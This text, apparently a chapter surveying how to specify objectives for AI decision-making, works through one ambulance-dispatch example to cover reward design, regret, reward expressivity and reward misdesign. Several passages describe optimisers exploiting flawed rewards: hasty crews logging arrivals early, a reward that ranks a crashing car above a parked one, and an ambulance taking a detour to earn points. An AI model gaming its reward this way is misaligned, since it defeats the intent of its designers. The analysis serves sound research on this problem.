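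Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then found that the worst case depends on where each objective has its zero. The same problem arises with the standby rules if we measure each by how much better it is than waiting north. Waiting north then scores 0 under every utility function, while waiting south could score as low as −.50 and waiting between as low as −.26. Worst-case optimisation now selects waiting north, although it selected waiting between when ending d was the zero point. Maximum regret doesn't depend on the zero point, because it compares each policy with the best one under the same utility function. In the robot's case, the best zero point was the average behaviour in the original environment, but they expect the right choice to vary between problems.

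They also compared two ways of taking the worst case. One finds the single objective that is worst for the whole journey, while the other finds the worst objective separately for each step. The second is more pessimistic, because there may be no single objective that is that bad at every step. But it worked better in their tests, since a small sample of objectives might include a different one penalising each new kind of ground but none that penalises them all.

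The method's main weakness is that it makes a robot as cautious about good surprises as about bad ones, so a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. It also assumes that errors in stated objectives are random rather than systematic. The tests involved no human participants.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) applies the same idea to several stated objectives. The dispatcher could write one objective for quiet nights, another for floods and a third for big football matches, without having to find one that works in every situation. The program treats each as evidence and looks for intended objectives that would explain them all. The intended objective may also be more complex than anything the person could write down. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) allows for this by letting the set of possible intended objectives differ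 from the set the person chose from.

### Completing first or keeping the set

A designer with several compatible utilities can complete the preferences by choosing one utility to optimise, or carry the whole set into the optimisation. Completing them first takes less computation because it leaves an ordinary optimisation problem, and the designer can reuse the chosen utility when the environment changes. If the designer keeps the whole set, optimising for the worst case requires a larger linear program, and minimising regret requires the slower three-step procedure.

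Keeping the set is also more cautious, though how much more depends on the criterion and the set. If the set contains only the two utility functions from the earlier comparison, in which one of b and c is worth .8 and the other .4, the worst-case criterion selects the coin toss, which guarantees .60. If the set contains every pair of values from 0 to 1 for b and c, the criterion selects waiting between, which guarantees .32. Including implausible utility functions therefore makes the design worse for the plausible ones.

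The main argument for keeping the set is that an optimiser exploits errors in a single utility function. Among thousands of policies, some will have high scores because they are good, and others because the fitted utility overvalues them. The harder the optimiser searches, the more it favours policies of the second kind. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, models this by writing the fitted reward as

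r = αq + (1 − α)s

where q is true quality, s is some irrelevant feature that the fitted reward also values, and α measures how accurate the reward is. Optimisation multiplies the original probability of each option by a factor proportional to exp(r/λ), so a smaller λ means stronger optimisation.

Suppose an ambulance crew can handle a call carefully, with a true quality of .9, or hastily, with a quality of .5. Hasty crews also report their arrival early, which improves the response times in the log. If α = .6, and s is 1 for hasty work and 0 for careful work, the fitted rewards are .70 for hasty and .54 for careful. Starting from equal proportions, optimisation has the following effect:

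| Optimisation | Hasty calls | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | .70 |
| λ = 1 | 54% | .68 |
| λ = .1 | 83% | .57 |
| λ = .02 | over 99.9% | .50 |

Suppose the designer's set also contains a utility that gives no credit for early reports. The lowest score across the set is .54 for careful work and .50 for hasty work, so worst-case optimisation selects careful work. Minimising maximum regret also selects careful work. But neither rule protects against a mistake that every utility in the set shares.

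The designer can also combine the two approaches by completing the preference, optimising it, and then calculating the result's maximum regret over the original set. If the regret is small, the choice of completion hardly mattered. In the ambulance case, setting x = y = 1/2 and choosing north gives a maximum regret of .50, so the designer should ask the dispatcher another question.

### Keeping preferences out of the prediction

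The table of standby rules contains only the probabilities of the four endings. The designer applies the utilities when comparing the rules, so a new answer from the dispatcher changes the comparison but not the table. Machine-learning systems often combine the two steps by training the predictive model to avoid the errors that its users consider worst. Gans argues that designers should usually keep the steps separate.

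Suppose a model estimates the probability q that a call is life-threatening. Missing an emergency costs 7 and sending an ambulance needlessly costs 3. The expected costs are equal when 7q = 3(1 − q), so the dispatcher should send an ambulance if q is at least .3. The alternative is to give errors on real emergencies a weight of 7 and errors on false alarms a weight of 3 during training. The model then reports

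7q / [7q + 3(1 − q)]

and the dispatcher sends an ambulance if this is at least one half. That happens exactly when q is at least .3, so the two methods appear to be equivalent.

Building preferences into training and applying them afterwards are equivalent only if the model learns the same things either way. Training has limited data and computing power, and the weights affect which distinctions are worth learning. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, building preferences into training makes a model's estimates less spread out around the same average, so the model distinguishes less well between calls. Better information can't make a decision worse for someone who uses it correctly, so the model trained without preferences is at least as good for every decision made by maximising expected utility.

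For example, suppose that training without preferences produces a model that estimates .05 for half the calls and .35 for the other half. The dispatcher sends ambulances to the second half, at an average cost of 1.15 per call. If weighted training produces estimates of only .12 and .28, both fall below the .3 threshold, so the dispatcher never sends an ambulance and the average cost rises to 1.40. Changing the threshold can't restore distinctions the model didn't learn.

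Gans acknowledges that the conditions matter a great deal. With the most common kind of weighted training, the proof requires that neither weight be above 1. Weights of 1 and 3/7 meet this condition and express the same preference as 7 and 3. But they also shrink the penalty for errors, which reduces the incentive to learn anything, so the result depends partly on a convention about scale. For calls with q = .3, the incentive under Gans's formula is 71% of its unweighted level with weights of 1 and 3/7, and five times its unweighted level with weights of 7 and 3.

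The proof also assumes that one of the two models is more informative than the other overall. But a model with limited capacity might be able to distinguish 20% risks from 40% risks, or 70% from 90%, but not both. Only the first distinction affects whether the dispatcher should send an ambulance, so weighted training could be better if it led the model to learn that one. Gans reports that David Autor and colleagues have found cases where training without preferences and adjusting afterwards worked better, even when measured by the weighted objective. These cases support the argument in practice but don't show that it holds generally.

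Another exception arises when users struggle with probabilities. Gans cites an experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists often overrode accurate, confident predictions from an AI system with worse judgements of their own. A less informative model may be better for such users if the attention it saves is worth more than the information it loses. However, this assumes that they have to use the model's output directly. The designer could instead train the model without preferences and show the dispatcher a simple recommendation on whether to send an ambulance.

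Gans extends the argument to language models that developers train on human comparisons. This training makes answers with a high fitted reward more common, which helps if the objective is stable and the reward is accurate. If users have different objectives, or their objectives change, a model trained for one objective may rarely produce the answers that are best for another. Generating many answers and selecting one according to the current objective would then be better. Gans's proof compares the trained model with an ideal procedure that always finds the best possible answer. Real systems can generate only a limited number of answers in the time a user will wait, so training for a single objective may be better in practice.

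## Turning an informal decision problem into one an algorithm can solve

The table of standby rules gave the designer three rules, four endings, and the chance of each ending under each rule. A dispatcher who simply asks where the ambulance should wait has supplied none of this. Someone has to turn the question into a form that an algorithm can accept, and each part of that form involves a choice:

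| The algorithm needs | In the ambulance example | An example of what this leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Options | Three places to wait | Moving the ambulance during the shift |
| States | Who calls, and which roads are clear | Whether a crew member falls ill |
| Outcomes | Which districts the ambulance reaches in time | How late it is when it misses |
| Probabilities | One figure for each ending under each rule | The difference between summer and winter |
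| Objective | Highest expected utility for one shift | Fairness between the districts over a year |

The designer has to make these choices before measuring any preferences. To determine u(b), for example, the designer asks the dispatcher to compare b with a gamble between a and d, and so must already be treating "only the north" as a single outcome with a single value.

### Small worlds

Leonard Savage called a simplified description of this kind a small world. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he contrasted two proverbs. Following "Look before you leap" to its limit would mean choosing one plan for one's whole life, allowing for everything that might happen, which Savage thought nobody could do. Following "Cross that bridge when you come to it" means isolating a small part of the situation and leaving the rest for later. In practice everyone has to do this to some extent, but Savage could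 give no general rule for choosing the small world and regarded the choice as a matter of judgement and experience.

A small world merges states that a more detailed description would separate. Each of its outcomes is also a gamble over what happens next. If the ambulance reaches only the northern patient, for instance, that patient may still die. Giving this outcome, b, a fixed value does no harm if the patient's chance of survival is the same under every rule that leads to b. If the chance differs between rules, the choice of small world can change which rule is best.

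The same problem can affect d, in which the ambulance reaches neither district in time. Suppose u(b) and u(c) are both .5, so waiting north scores .55 and waiting between scores .54. An ambulance that waits between the districts and misses both deadlines may miss them by only a minute or two. If the dispatcher thinks a near miss is worth .1, and waiting north never leads to one, waiting between scores .54 + .24 × .1 = .564 and becomes the better rule.

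A designer can check for this by splitting an outcome and seeing whether the best rule changes. But more outcomes require more questions. Splitting each of the four endings in two would leave six unknown utilities instead of two.

### What counts as a decision problem

Textbooks on decision-making tend to classify problems by the method that solves them. Colorni and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *What is a decision problem?*, start instead with what the client wants. They define a decision problem as dividing a set of options into classes that matter to the client. There are four kinds, depending on how the client compares the options and whether some classes are better than others:

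| | Ordered classes | Unordered classes |
|---|---|---|
| Options compared with each other | Ranking | Clustering |
| Options compared with a standard | Rating | Assignment |

Choosing a standby rule is a ranking problem with two classes, the chosen rule and the rest. If the dispatcher instead asked which rules meet a legal standard for response times, that would be a rating problem, and all of the rules might pass, or none. An algorithm that finds the best rule would not determine which rules meet the standard.

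Colorni and Tsoukiàs also identify information that only the client can provide, including the attributes that matter, the parts from which the options are built, and comparisons between options. An attribute matters if the client would choose between two otherwise identical options because of it. The client doesn't have to say how important one attribute is relative to another, because the analyst can work this out from the comparisons. So a designer can avoid asking the dispatcher whether speed is "more important" than safety, which is hard to answer without knowing how much of each is being compared.

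In one example, a client wants to cover a city of 20 districts with as few facilities as possible, where a facility covers the adjacent districts. Each district either gets a facility or doesn't, so there are 2²⁰ (about a million) options. The program minimises the number of facilities while requiring that at least one facility covers each district.

This formulation requires full coverage, whatever it costs. If four facilities could cover 19 districts but not all 20, the program would add a fifth just for the last district. If this is too expensive, the client can make coverage a second objective, which is also consistent with the words "cover the city". The program then needs 20 more variables to record which districts are covered, and the client has to say how much coverage is worth.

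They also leave open whether a facility covers the district it stands in. Suppose there are three districts in a row. If a facility covers its own district, one in the middle is enough. If it doesn't, the middle district also needs a facility next door, so the city needs two. Language models can now draft such a program from a written description, but a draft that runs without errors may still get this wrong. Comparing its answer with a known correct answer will catch some mistakes, but not a missing condition that makes no difference in the test data, such as a budget limit higher than the cheapest solution requires.

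### Where the options come from

Clients often have only a vague idea of their options, and Colorni and Tsoukiàs argue that constructing the set of options is itself a decision problem. The analyst starts with a rough set and divides it up. If the client is unhappy with the result, the analyst adds options or attributes and tries again until the client is satisfied.

One example is Alice, who is considering submitting a paper to a selective conference. She can buy a cheap plane ticket now, but her department will refund it only if the conference accepts her paper. If she waits, the price may rise above the department's budget. Because the chance of acceptance is low, a cautious person would not submit at all, which Alice finds frustrating.

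The analyst then notices that "cost" combines the price of the ticket with the price of reserving it. Separating them suggests an option that optimising over the original ones could not have found. Alice could pay a small fee to hold the cheap fare until the decision arrives. Suppose the chance of acceptance is 20%, the ticket costs $500, and attending is worth $2,000 to Alice after paying the fare. Buying now has an expected value of .2 × $2,000 − .8 × $500 = $0, while holding the fare for a $20 fee has an expected value of .2 × $2,000 − $20 = $380.

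The ambulance example has already changed in this way. Tossing a coin between north and south was not one of the three original rules, but it is often better than waiting between the districts. The process has no natural end, because a satisfied client may not have thought of anything better.

### Actions known only by description

Savage's theory defines an action by its outcome in every state, but people usually know an action only by a short description. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021), in *Language-based decisions*, give the example of a policymaker deciding whether to raise the minimum wage to $15. The description fixes the wage but not the side effects, such as how many businesses will close. Two people with the same values and the same beliefs about the world may disagree about the policy because they fill in the missing details differently.

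Bjorndahl and Halpern write do(φ) for the action of making a statement φ true. They suppose that a person interprets do(φ) as a move to the closest state in which φ is true, where closeness depends on the person's own view of the world. Philosophers use the same idea to explain statements about what would have happened if things had been different.

Closeness can be inferred from preferences. Suppose the dispatcher says to keep the ambulance "in the north", which could mean at the base or in the market square. We can ask the dispatcher to compare "at the base or in the square" with "at the base". If the dispatcher is indifferent between these, we treat the base as at least as close as the square. If the dispatcher also strictly prefers one of the two places to the other, this shows that "in the north" means the base. (If the dispatcher doesn't care which it is, the test can't tell us, but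 then the designer doesn't need to know.)

Bjorndahl and Halpern prove that if a complete preference over described actions satisfies four axioms, we can construct states, probabilities, utilities and a measure of closeness that explain it. The person acts as if they made each vague action definite and then maximised expected utility. The designer therefore does not have to impose a list of states and outcomes that the person has never considered. The theory can also represent someone who reacts differently to two equivalent descriptions, such as "every citizen will earn at least $15 an hour" and "every employer must pay at least $15 an hour".

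The practical difficulty is the number of questions. The theorem assumes preferences over every full description of the world and every pair of them joined by "or". With only ten yes-or-no facts, there are 1,024 full descriptions and 523,776 pairs. A designer can still use the test on the few ambiguities that seem likely to matter.

### Why dynamic programming has changed few decisions

Dynamic programming is the standard method for finding an optimal policy for a sequence of decisions. It starts with the last decision, finds the best action in each situation, and works backwards. Richard Bellman named it in 1950, and it became central to economics and engineering. But *Has dynamic programming improved decision making?* (Rust, 2018) finds surprisingly few cases in which it has helped people or firms make better decisions.

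Rust considers three explanations. People may already behave as if they had solved the problem. They may not know about dynamic programming, or may be unable to formulate their problem. Or their problems may be too complex for anyone to solve. Rust doubts the first explanation, partly because of experiments in which the correct answer is known. In one, people made 32 rounds of decisions about savings and health, and achieved 69% to 77% of the utility that dynamic programming would have given them.

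Computing time is a real obstacle. For some problems with continuous decisions, the worst-case computing time grows in proportion to (1/ε)ᵈ, where ε is the permitted error and d is the number of variables. Doubling the number of variables squares this figure. If the decision is a choice from a short list, a method that uses random sampling needs time proportional to at most (d/ε)⁴, so doubling the number of variables multiplies the bound by only 16. Rawat (2026) reports in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* that exact dynamic programming still works only for small problems and those we can convert into small ones, though reinforcement learning can find approximate solutions to larger ones.

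Breaking a problem into parts often helps. Rust describes replacing a steel company's inventory problem, which had 18,000 variables, with about 9,000 problems of two variables each. This is again a choice of small world, since it assumes that the decision about one product hardly affects the others.

Rust's clearest example of a success for individuals is MaxiFi, a financial planning program developed by the economist Laurence Kotlikoff's company. It had over 100,000 customers, who paid $99 a year. The program asks people when they want to retire and how they would like their spending to vary with age, then finds the plan that comes closest to this pattern given their income. Users can also change the assumptions and see how the plan changes.

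The program simplifies the problem by asking users for a maximum age and planning up to that age, and Kotlikoff said it did not yet use full dynamic programming under uncertainty. No one had measured whether the program made its customers better off, and Rust notes that it isn't clear how to measure this. Customers paid a fee, which is evidence that they valued the advice but not that they followed it.

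In *Dynamic Programming*, Burt looks back at an article he co-wrote twenty years earlier on using dynamic programming to manage farms. He had expected the method to be in routine use twenty years later, but it was not, even though he had no doubt that it was useful. A logistics specialist writing for INFORMS (2024), the professional association for operations research, expects that few decision-makers in organisations have heard of the method.

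Rust thinks the main obstacle is that real problems are vague. Programs have learned to play Go better than any person because the rules define the problem completely, so a program can play against itself millions of times. Rust argues that a program that learns to give career advice would need a simulator of careers, which we could build only if we already understood the problem.

### When a sum of rewards can express a ranking

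Most reinforcement learning algorithms require the objective to be a sum of rewards, one for each step. The reward hypothesis, due to Richard Sutton, is that everything we mean by goals can be expressed in this way. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, test it for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action (and possibly the next state). They consider three ways of describing what a designer wants:

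1. A set of acceptable policies.
2. A partial ranking of policies.
3. A partial ranking of trajectories of a given length.

A reward function expresses a ranking if the total rewards, possibly with later steps counting for less, follow the same order. It expresses a set of acceptable policies if those policies and no others have the highest total. Abel and colleagues prove that each of the three descriptions includes cases that no Markov reward can express.

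Suppose an ambulance makes one trip by day and one by night, each to the old hospital or the new one. The dispatcher wants to split the trips between the hospitals, so the only acceptable policies are "old by day, new by night" and "new by day, old by night". For the first to beat "old both times", a night trip to the new hospital must earn more reward than a night trip to the old one. But for the second to beat "new both times", the night trip to the old hospital must earn more, which is a contradiction. The same contradiction arises if the dispatcher ranks the four trajectories instead of the policies.

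Another counterexample involves a state that the ambulance never reaches. Suppose two policies keep the ambulance north of the river and differ only in what the crew would do at the southern base. Under any reward function, they earn the same reward from the start, so none can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues regard such policies as equally good, so this counterexample matters only to someone who cares what the crew would do in states it never reaches. The hospital example is more serious, since the dispatcher cares only about what actually happens.

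A less strict definition, which only requires acceptable policies to outscore unacceptable ones, helps in some cases. Suppose the dispatcher accepts anything except "new both times". For the three acceptable policies to tie, the hospitals must earn equal rewards by day and equal rewards by night, so the fourth policy ties as well. Under the less strict definition, one point for each trip to the old hospital is enough, because the totals are 2, 1, 1 and 0. However, an algorithm maximising this reward will always choose the old hospital, which the dispatcher accepts but doesn't particularly want.

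Abel and colleagues also give polynomial-time algorithms that find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. This is possible because a policy's value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so each requirement is a linear inequality.

If no reward function exists, the designer can change the formulation. Adding "which hospital the ambulance used by day" to the state solves the hospital problem, because the reward at night can then depend on it. A reward machine similarly gives the reward function a small memory of its own. The designer can also use temporal logic to state requirements about the order of events. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* shows that both reward machines and temporal logic can express a ranking of policies in an alternating two-state environment that Markov rewards can't. But temporal logic can't completely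 replace Markov rewards, because it can't express some of the rankings they can.

The designer can also use several reward functions at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that this is always enough to characterise a set of deterministic policies. In the hospital example, one reward function could count trips to the old hospital and the other trips to the new one. The acceptable policies are those that score at least 1 on each. The paper does not give a general algorithm for finding the reward functions.

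### The condition behind summed reward

If the reward may depend on the whole history, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are enough to guarantee that a reward can express the preferences. The designer can give no reward until the end, then a final reward equal to the trajectory's utility. Bowling and colleagues find that a reward that depends only on the current observation and action requires one more axiom, which concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different continuations.

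Let t be a step, and let tA be that step followed by the lottery A. The axiom requires that there be a number γ for each step, not less than zero, such that for all A and B the person is indifferent between two mixtures:

- tA with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise
- tB with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise

Since the person maximises expected utility, this is equivalent to

u(tA) − u(tB) = γ[u(A) − u(B)]

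A step that has already happened can shrink or stretch the difference in utility between two continuations, but it can't reverse which one is preferred. If B is the empty continuation, with a utility of zero, then u(tA) = u(t) + γu(A). We can call u(t) the reward for the step. Applying the equation to each later step in turn gives the utility of a trajectory as a sum of rewards, each multiplied by the γs of the steps before it. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms together are necessary and sufficient for utility to take this form.

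The dispatcher's preference for sharing the work violates the new axiom. The dispatcher prefers to use the new hospital at night after a day trip to the old one, but the old hospital at night after a day trip to the new one, so changing the first step reverses the ranking of the continuations.

### Optimal policies without a reward

A preference may also fail to fit any reward because it violates the original axioms. Even a reward that depends on the whole history can't then express it. Colaço Carr and colleagues give an example of "unacceptable risk", a precise version of the preference for no chance of a disaster over any chance of it. Let q be the probability of disaster under a lottery. The lottery's score is

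- its expected utility, if q = 0
- β·e^q, if q is above 0

Here β is a number lower than the utility of any trajectory. It also has to be negative, because otherwise a greater risk would score better. If β = −1 and all utilities are between 0 and 1, a 1% risk scores −1.01 and a 10% risk scores −1.11, while any safe lottery scores at least 0.

No reward can express this ranking, because it violates continuity. Continuity requires some mixture of a good safe outcome and a disaster to be exactly as good as a slightly worse safe outcome, and under this ranking no mixture is.

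A designer might instead try a large penalty for the disaster, but the size needed depends on the environment. Suppose an ambulance reaches a flooded ford. Waiting for the water to fall is safe and worth .3. Driving through is worth .9 if it succeeds, but carries a 20% risk of a fatal crash. With a penalty of K for the crash, driving scores .72 − .2K, so any penalty above 2.1 makes the ambulance wait. If the risk is only .1%, the penalty has to be above about 599. For a fixed, finite list of policies, some penalty is large enough to exclude every risky policy when a safe one is available, but no single penalty is large enough for every environment.

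No reward expresses this preference, but it has an optimal policy because it is complete and transitive and satisfies Colaço Carr and colleagues' half of the independence axiom. We can find the policy by dynamic programming, using comparisons instead of numbers. Starting at the last step, we choose an action whose lottery is at least as good as any other action's, then do the same at each earlier step. Because the preference satisfies that half of the axiom, improving what happens later never makes the whole plan worse.

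Suppose an ambulance can take the hill road, which is safe and worth .5, or the river road, which leads to a ford. The ford is clear half the time, in which case the journey is worth .9. We start with the choice at the ford. If it is flooded, we wait, because waiting is worth .3 and taking a 20% risk scores −1.22. The river road is therefore worth .5 × .3 + .5 × .9 = .6, so the best policy is to take it and wait if the ford is flooded. We could find this policy without finding a reward, by tracking only the chance of disaster and the expected utility.

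Colaço Carr and colleagues also show that an agent that remembers only some features of the past can still act optimally exactly when, for any group of equally long histories it can't distinguish, at least one action is best after every history in the group. In the hospital example, an ambulance that remembers only whether it is day or night doesn't meet this condition, because the best hospital at night depends on where it went by day. Going to the old hospital by day and the new one by night still gives the best result from the start, but going to the new hospital at night would be wrong if the day trip had somehow gone there too.

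### The nearest reward

If a designer has to use an algorithm that requires Markov rewards, the next best thing is a reward that comes close to expressing the preference. Drago, Mussi and Metelli, in *A Theoretical Perspective on Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, find one by solving a quadratic programme. They start with a strict ranking of all the trajectories and look for utilities u and rewards r that minimise

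η = Σ [u(τ) − total reward of τ]², summing over all trajectories τ

The best trajectory must have a utility of 1 and the worst 0, and each trajectory's utility must exceed the next-ranked one's by at least a chosen amount ε. The problem is convex, so standard software can solve it. Given the utilities, ordinary least squares gives the best rewards. With two or more steps, many reward functions are equally good, because moving reward from one step to another leaves the totals unchanged. If a Markov reward can express the ranking, η is zero.

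Drago and colleagues prove that the best policy under the rewards scores at most 2√η below the best policy under u. Replacing u with the total reward changes any policy's expected score by at most √η. The bound is twice that because, in the worst case, the replacement lowers the score of the best policy under u by √η and raises another policy's score by the same amount. If the ranking is partial and needs m utilities to represent, the bound becomes 2√(mη).

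We can apply this to the hospital example if the dispatcher ranks all four trajectories. With ε = .1, these two solutions both have the lowest possible error, η = .3025:

| Day, night | Rank | First utility | First total reward | Second utility | Second total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, new | 1 | 1 | .725 | 1 | .725 |
| New, old | 2 | .2 | −.075 | .9 | .625 |
| Old, old | 3 | .1 | .375 | .8 | 1.075 |
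| New, new | 4 | 0 | .275 | 0 | .275 |

The first reward function selects the dispatcher's favourite trajectory. The second selects "old both times", which the dispatcher ranks third. Their errors are equal, so the programme does not rank the first solution above the second.

The bound doesn't help here either, because it allows a shortfall of up to 1.1 when the utilities range only from 0 to 1. More importantly, the bound applies to the utilities in the solution, which the programme selected partly because they were easy to match with rewards. If the first utilities are the dispatcher's real ones and the designer uses the second reward function, the loss is 0.9. A designer can avoid this by first measuring the utilities with questions about gambles and then fitting only the rewards.

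The programme also needs a variable for every trajectory, so it is practical only for short problems or a sample of trajectories.

### Objectives written by hand

Designers often write the reward function themselves. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2023), W. Bradley Knox and colleagues applied eight simple checks to published reward functions for self-driving cars and found flaws in nearly all the functions. One check calculates how often a car could crash before it scored lower than a parked car. For example, suppose a car gets one point for each kilometre and loses 100 for each crash. A car that crashes every 200 kilometres gains 200 points for each 100 it loses, so the reward function ranks it above a parked car, which most people would not do.

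This check needs no training or data. The designer only has to make a comparison they already know how to make, like the dispatcher's choice between two gambles. A designer who finds a mistake can correct the number, but if the state leaves something out, there may be no numbers that give sensible answers to every such comparison.

Designers usually adjust a reward function by trial and error, training an agent and changing the numbers until it behaves well. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Serena Booth and colleagues used computer experiments to show that designers can overfit a reward function to a particular learning algorithm and its settings, so that it works less well with others. They found evidence of the same problem when they observed experts designing rewards. A reward function tuned this way partly describes the task and partly helps one algorithm learn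 it, so it is weaker evidence of what the designer wants. This is a problem for methods such as inverse reward design, which try to infer the designer's aims from the reward function.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts tended to judge how good each action was in each state separately, although the algorithm maximises the total. The resulting objective can be wrong even when each number looks reasonable. Suppose a designer gives an ambulance one point for each minute of driving towards a patient and none for standing still. The short road takes 8 minutes and earns 8 points, but a detour that takes 15 minutes earns 15, so the ambulance takes the detour.
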